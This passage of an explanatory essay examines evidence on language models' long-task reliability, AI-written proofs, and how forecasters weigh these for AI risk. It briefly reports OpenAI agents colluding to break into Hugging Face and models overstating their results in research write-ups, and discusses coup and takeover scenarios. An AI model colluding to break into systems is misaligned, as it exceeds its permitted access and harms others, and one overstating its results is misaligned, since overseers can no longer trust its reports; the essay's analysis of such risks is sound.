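Under the simple formula, a model with accuracy *p* per step can do ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps before its chance of a perfect run falls to *s*. For an even chance of a perfect run, 99% accuracy allows 69 steps and 99.9% allows 693. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer.

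The measured differences between models were large. GPT-5 could do 2,176 steps in one go with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models that had to answer without any working couldn't get past about six steps.

Sinha and colleagues also found one reason why error rates rise during a task. When they planted wrong answers earlier in the conversation, ordinary models made more mistakes later, and larger models were no less affected. A language model learns to continue text in a way that fits what came before, so earlier errors make further errors more likely. The reasoning models they tested this way didn't have the problem.

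If small errors are the cause, catching them should remove the collapse. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. In each request, they gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for only the next move and the resulting position. For each move, they collected answers until one had appeared three more times than any other, discarding any that were too long or badly formatted.

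The system made no errors. Meyerson and colleagues derive a formula in which requiring a lead of *k* votes cuts the odds of an error from (1 − *p*)/*p* to ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ. For a model that is wrong once in a thousand steps, a lead of three cuts the odds to about one in a billion. The experiment shows that the collapse at eight disks doesn't limit what can be built from such models, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4.1 mini can plan, because the researchers supplied the strategy.

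Voting works only if the errors are scattered across the moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) applied the same method to Checker Jumping and found it unreliable. Errors were rare on every move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas in Checker Jumping most moves were almost always right but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few "hard steps" wrong more than half the time. On those steps, extra votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time with 14 checkers of each colour and nearly every time with 16, but never with 15.

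This may be why Apple saw models fail earlier on some larger puzzles than on smaller ones, since a size can happen to include a position that a model consistently gets wrong. The hard steps also differed between models, which suggests that they aren't hard in themselves. When Pushkin and Abbé had the models work out eight moves ahead before committing to one, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour 76% of the time, whereas it never did with voting alone.

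Newer models do better on at least one of Apple's puzzle types. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeed at block-stacking tasks, even when the researchers disguise them as abstract graph problems.

But a test of stronger models found another collapse. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, had models reconstruct a hidden logical formula term by term. At each stage, the model got the terms found so far and 32 new examples, and had to cancel out the effect of the known terms to find the next one. With 127 known terms, this takes about 2,000 small calculations if the model uses every example.

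| Correct answers | 15 known terms | 127 known terms | 255 known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | 10 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 6 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | 10 of 10 | 50 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, running code | 10 of 10 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures with code were server errors. Guessing would succeed about once in 220 tries, so both models were close to chance without tools at the greatest depth.

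This result is relevant to both sides of the argument between Lawsen and Apple. In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools become valuable when the program for a problem is unknown and the model has to work it out. Koplow and colleagues' task nearly meets that condition, since they designed it themselves and generated the formulas at random. The models wrote working programs for it, so they must have had a method that applies at any depth.

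However, having the method didn't help the models much in carrying it out. In a further test on two small Qwen models, Koplow and colleagues let the model solve one stage with code, then left the program in view but switched off the ability to run it. At the next stage, both models were right less than 1% of the time. Apple similarly found that supplying the algorithm didn't help, and this result suggests that its finding holds beyond the Tower of Hanoi.

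### New proofs from unreliable calculators

Whether these results show a barrier to reasoning depends partly on what else such models can do. In August 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

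The result closest to Aaronson's own field came on November 23, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson described them that month in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The statement is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up products that take one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. The proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The complexity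 theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in a November 2026 post titled "VP ≠ VNP".

These proofs refute the strong version of Apple's suggestion. Nobody had a proof of VP ≠ VNP for a model to memorise, so contamination can't explain the result. Nor can the idea that models only repeat reasoning patterns from their training data in a slightly different form. In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues ask how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to handle more complex work. Apparently it can, if something catches the mistakes. A wrong step in a search for a proof wastes some time, but the model or the researchers can try again, whereas a wrong step at move 40 in Apple's test makes the whole answer wrong.

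For the same reason, the proofs are weak evidence about reliability. They show the ceiling, and people hear much less about the failed attempts. Fortnow made this point on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) in June, writing that for every AI proof there are hundreds of problems on which AI has made no progress. (He also described a "huge chasm" between the problems AI had solved by then and the Millennium Prize problems, which turned out to be a poor guide to the following three months.)

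The proofs also don't contradict Apple's narrower finding that reasoning models are bad at long, exact calculations without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both from the same year as the proofs, failed almost completely at a calculation that a short program does perfectly. The newest models, or the internal ones that found the proofs, might do much better. Even so, GPT-5's 2,176 steps correspond to roughly one error in 10,000, and at that rate a model working alone would almost certainly fail the million-move puzzle.

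## How forecasters and safety researchers weigh the failures

It's hard to judge how dangerous a model is when it can prove new theorems but can't finish a long calculation by itself. Some people think such failures make an AI catastrophe less likely, or at least delay it. Others think they show only that AI's abilities are uneven, so each possible harm needs its own assessment. Still others consider the failures themselves dangerous. These views can overlap, since a model might be too unreliable to plan a coup but still cause harm in a hospital.

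### Harms that need long, reliable plans

The LessWrong post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (eggsyntax, 2024) links the failures to when dangerous AI could arrive. The introduction to the series, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, gives three conditions that together would put dangerous AI at least one major breakthrough away: language models are incapable of certain kinds of reasoning, making them ten or a hundred times larger won't fix this, and software built around them can't adequately make up for it. For instance, an AI system that can't arrange a meeting between copies of itself seems unlikely to carry out a coup.

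These conditions look weaker now than they did in 2024. The next post in the series was titled *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*. The AI-written proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a basic inability to reason. A small model also completed a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi with the help of voting, although researchers had supplied the strategy.

A better argument for delay is that benchmarks make models look more useful than they are. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Benchmark designers often want to compare new models with older ones rather than with people, and they tend to choose tasks that are easy to mark. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks.

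Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on Epoch's own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of these newer models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Someone still has to find and fix what a model gets wrong.

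But a model can be a poor colleague and still be a useful accomplice, since an attacker may need only one success.

### Separate assessments for separate harms

A few days after Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", the researcher Lawrence Chan objected to drawing such broad conclusions from puzzles. His *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) compares Apple's paper with 60 years of similar arguments, in which critics concede that neural networks do impressive things, show that the networks fail in some simple or theoretical setting, and conclude that the impressive results are an illusion. In the late 1960s, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer can't represent "one or the other, but not both", though networks with more layers can.

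Chan thinks these arguments wrongly treat reasoning as all or nothing. Anyone with limited time and memory relies on rules of thumb that have worked before, so Chan would judge reasoning by how well those rules work in the situations people care about. Chan almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves without a mistake either, and would write a program instead.

Chan takes some limitations seriously, including models' sensitivity to wording and their tendency to make things up. But Chan thinks a good critique should address the abilities that people hope for or fear, and explain why researchers won't be able to fix the weakness. This standard seems fair for both sides, so someone who warns of a particular harm should also show that models have the abilities it requires, or soon will.

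The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, sketched a test that would meet this demand. Testers would have a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. This would be expensive, so researchers would also design cheaper tests, chosen so that a model that fails them would very probably fail the expensive one too. Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, which doesn't stand in for any obvious harm, such a test stands in for a specific one, so failing it lowers the estimated risk.

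In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner gives reasons why the unevenness might last as models improve, although many people expect it to disappear. Developers can train models intensively on maths and code because a program can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check a business strategy. A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a prompt, but an employee can't paste in the knowledge of which colleague to ask when the official guidance is out of date. Models may also keep struggling with physical work and in settings where adversaries try to make them fail.

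Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that uneven AI could still be disruptive and risky. Much depends on which abilities arrive first. If models become good at attacking computer systems before they become good at defending them, later improvements in defence will come too late for some victims. Toner also tentatively suggests that people may keep working with AI for a long time and make up for its weaknesses. If so, the example of the coup is less reassuring, because human conspirators could handle tasks the AI does badly, such as scheduling meetings.

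Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that the weaknesses of Anthropic's newest model are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that models still make simple errors, but a collection of them is becoming a less useful guide to what a model can't do.

### Failures that cause harm

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, welcomed Apple's results. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he called them "pretty devastating" for language models and thought models like Claude or o3 were very unlikely to lead to general AI. He accepted that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers to do such things reliably.

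Marcus sees little understanding in the models and considerable danger in relying on them, so their failures don't reassure him. He doubts that anyone can make AI safe without making it reliable, and he wouldn't trust an unreliable system with global infrastructure. He also warns that a model's success on small puzzles can mislead people into thinking it has a general solution. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he adds that models become less trustworthy as problems get more complex and less like their training data.

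Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, similarly argues in Stokel-Walker's *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (2026) that AI doesn't understand the world because it doesn't inhabit it, and that its blind spots can be really dangerous. The article describes an experiment in which a user told a therapy chatbot about losing a job and asked for tall bridges nearby. The chatbot listed some and missed the suicidal intent. As in the car-wash mistake, the model answered the literal question but missed what the situation implied, an error that can cause harm without any planning by the model.

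Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure what kind of failure to expect. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would have low error-incoherence.

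Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, generally with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions don't fully explain this, because the pattern also appeared when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to become less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

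Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a bad goal. Their measure, incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency, so a rise in it doesn't show that accidents will become more common. If a model's total error falls from 20 to 2 while its incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, the error from inconsistency still falls from 10 to 1.8.

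The experiments also used tasks with well-defined targets, so they provide little evidence about what happens when developers train a model towards the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues worry that consistent errors would dominate in that case as models improve. Some real failures have also been far from random. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on how OpenAI agents had worked together the month before to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

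### The same error rate in different harms

How much protection unreliability gives varies enormously with the harm. The figures below are invented, and they assume that errors are independent.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| An attacker tries 20 times, and each try works 10% of the time | 88% chance that at least one try works |
| A plan has 500 steps, each right 99% of the time, with no checking | 0.7% chance that every step is right |
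| The same plan, but the system catches and redoes nine in ten wrong steps | 60% chance that every step is right |
| A hospital relies on 1,000 answers, each right 99.9% of the time | 63% chance that at least one answer is wrong |

A model that fails nine times out of ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). Such a model is useless for most jobs, but it is good enough for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked and suffers no penalty for the others. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 0.7% chance of completing a 500-step plan without an error (0.99⁵⁰⁰). This second case best supports the argument that reasoning failures delay the risk, but even there the protection largely disappears once the system can find most of its own mistakes.

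The chance that repeated attempts succeed also depends on whether the attempts are independent. A 10% success rate could also mean that a model succeeds 20% of the time against half of all targets and never against the rest. Twenty tries against a random target would then work only 49% of the time. That would protect half of the targets, but an attacker who doesn't care which target they hit can move on to another.

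### Longer and more realistic work

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5 this was 2 hours 17 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The length for 80% success was only 25 minutes. If GPT-5 failed at a constant rate per minute of work, the 80% figure would be about 44 minutes. So it probably failed some short tasks for reasons other than their length, as one would expect from a model with uneven abilities.

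In METR's measurements, the length of task that the best models can complete has recently doubled about every four months, compared with the seven months METR first reported in 2025. At the newer pace, it grows eightfold in a year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a prominent critic of AI hype, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't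 surprised by the weak results.

Testers can't necessarily find a model's limits from its visible failures. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. But it also solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That is one ability relevant to harm, and the tests alone couldn't settle whether the model had it.

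The successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but METR (2026) again thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Hacking is one of the tasks where a model can try repeatedly and check each result, because an exploit either works or doesn't. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The forum post *Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat companies' documents about new models as advertising. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), nevertheless found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

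Keeping such a model private delays public access to similar abilities for only a limited time. Mantell and Stewart report that the best model anyone can download scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best private models did six or seven months earlier.

AI research is harder to check, and models have done much worse at inventing new methods. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI had two models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results in their write-ups. Overstating results is a serious weakness in a system meant to work alone, because the person reading the write-up may not notice that anything went wrong.

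A model that can't do research alone can still make researchers faster. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

### Why forecasters shortened their timelines

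Such speed-ups, rather than puzzle scores, led to the most dramatic recent change in forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", forecasts when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Before then, Daniel Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, and he gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The update also puts the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

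Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used to rely heavily on METR's task lengths for their forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), they wrote that this method was serviceable but had huge weaknesses. Nobody knows what task length would show that AI could replace a company's programmers, or whether any length would. Their forecasts now also use two other measures, the speed-up that AI gives programmers and the revenue of AI companies.

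The biggest reason for the November change was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Simple extrapolations from the new evidence mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and their full model gave February 2027.

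Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, says experts have shortened their forecasts because AI is speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop.

Lifland and colleagues don't include the reversal curse, GSM-Symbolic or "The Illusion of Thinking" among the reasons they summarise. The omission makes some sense, because an estimate of how fast a company progresses already includes the time its researchers lose to the models' mistakes. If brittle reasoning made the models useless for research, there would be no speed-up to measure.

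But the current speed-up depends on people who choose the problems and catch the errors. The forecast is about AI that can work without those people, which requires the kind of judgment that METR and Epoch found lacking. These failures of judgment are much more relevant to the forecast than failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The METR report was heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind it.

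Other forecasters accept the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome. He also reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

Past forecasts give some support to both sides. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project also expected faster progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo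 (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July.
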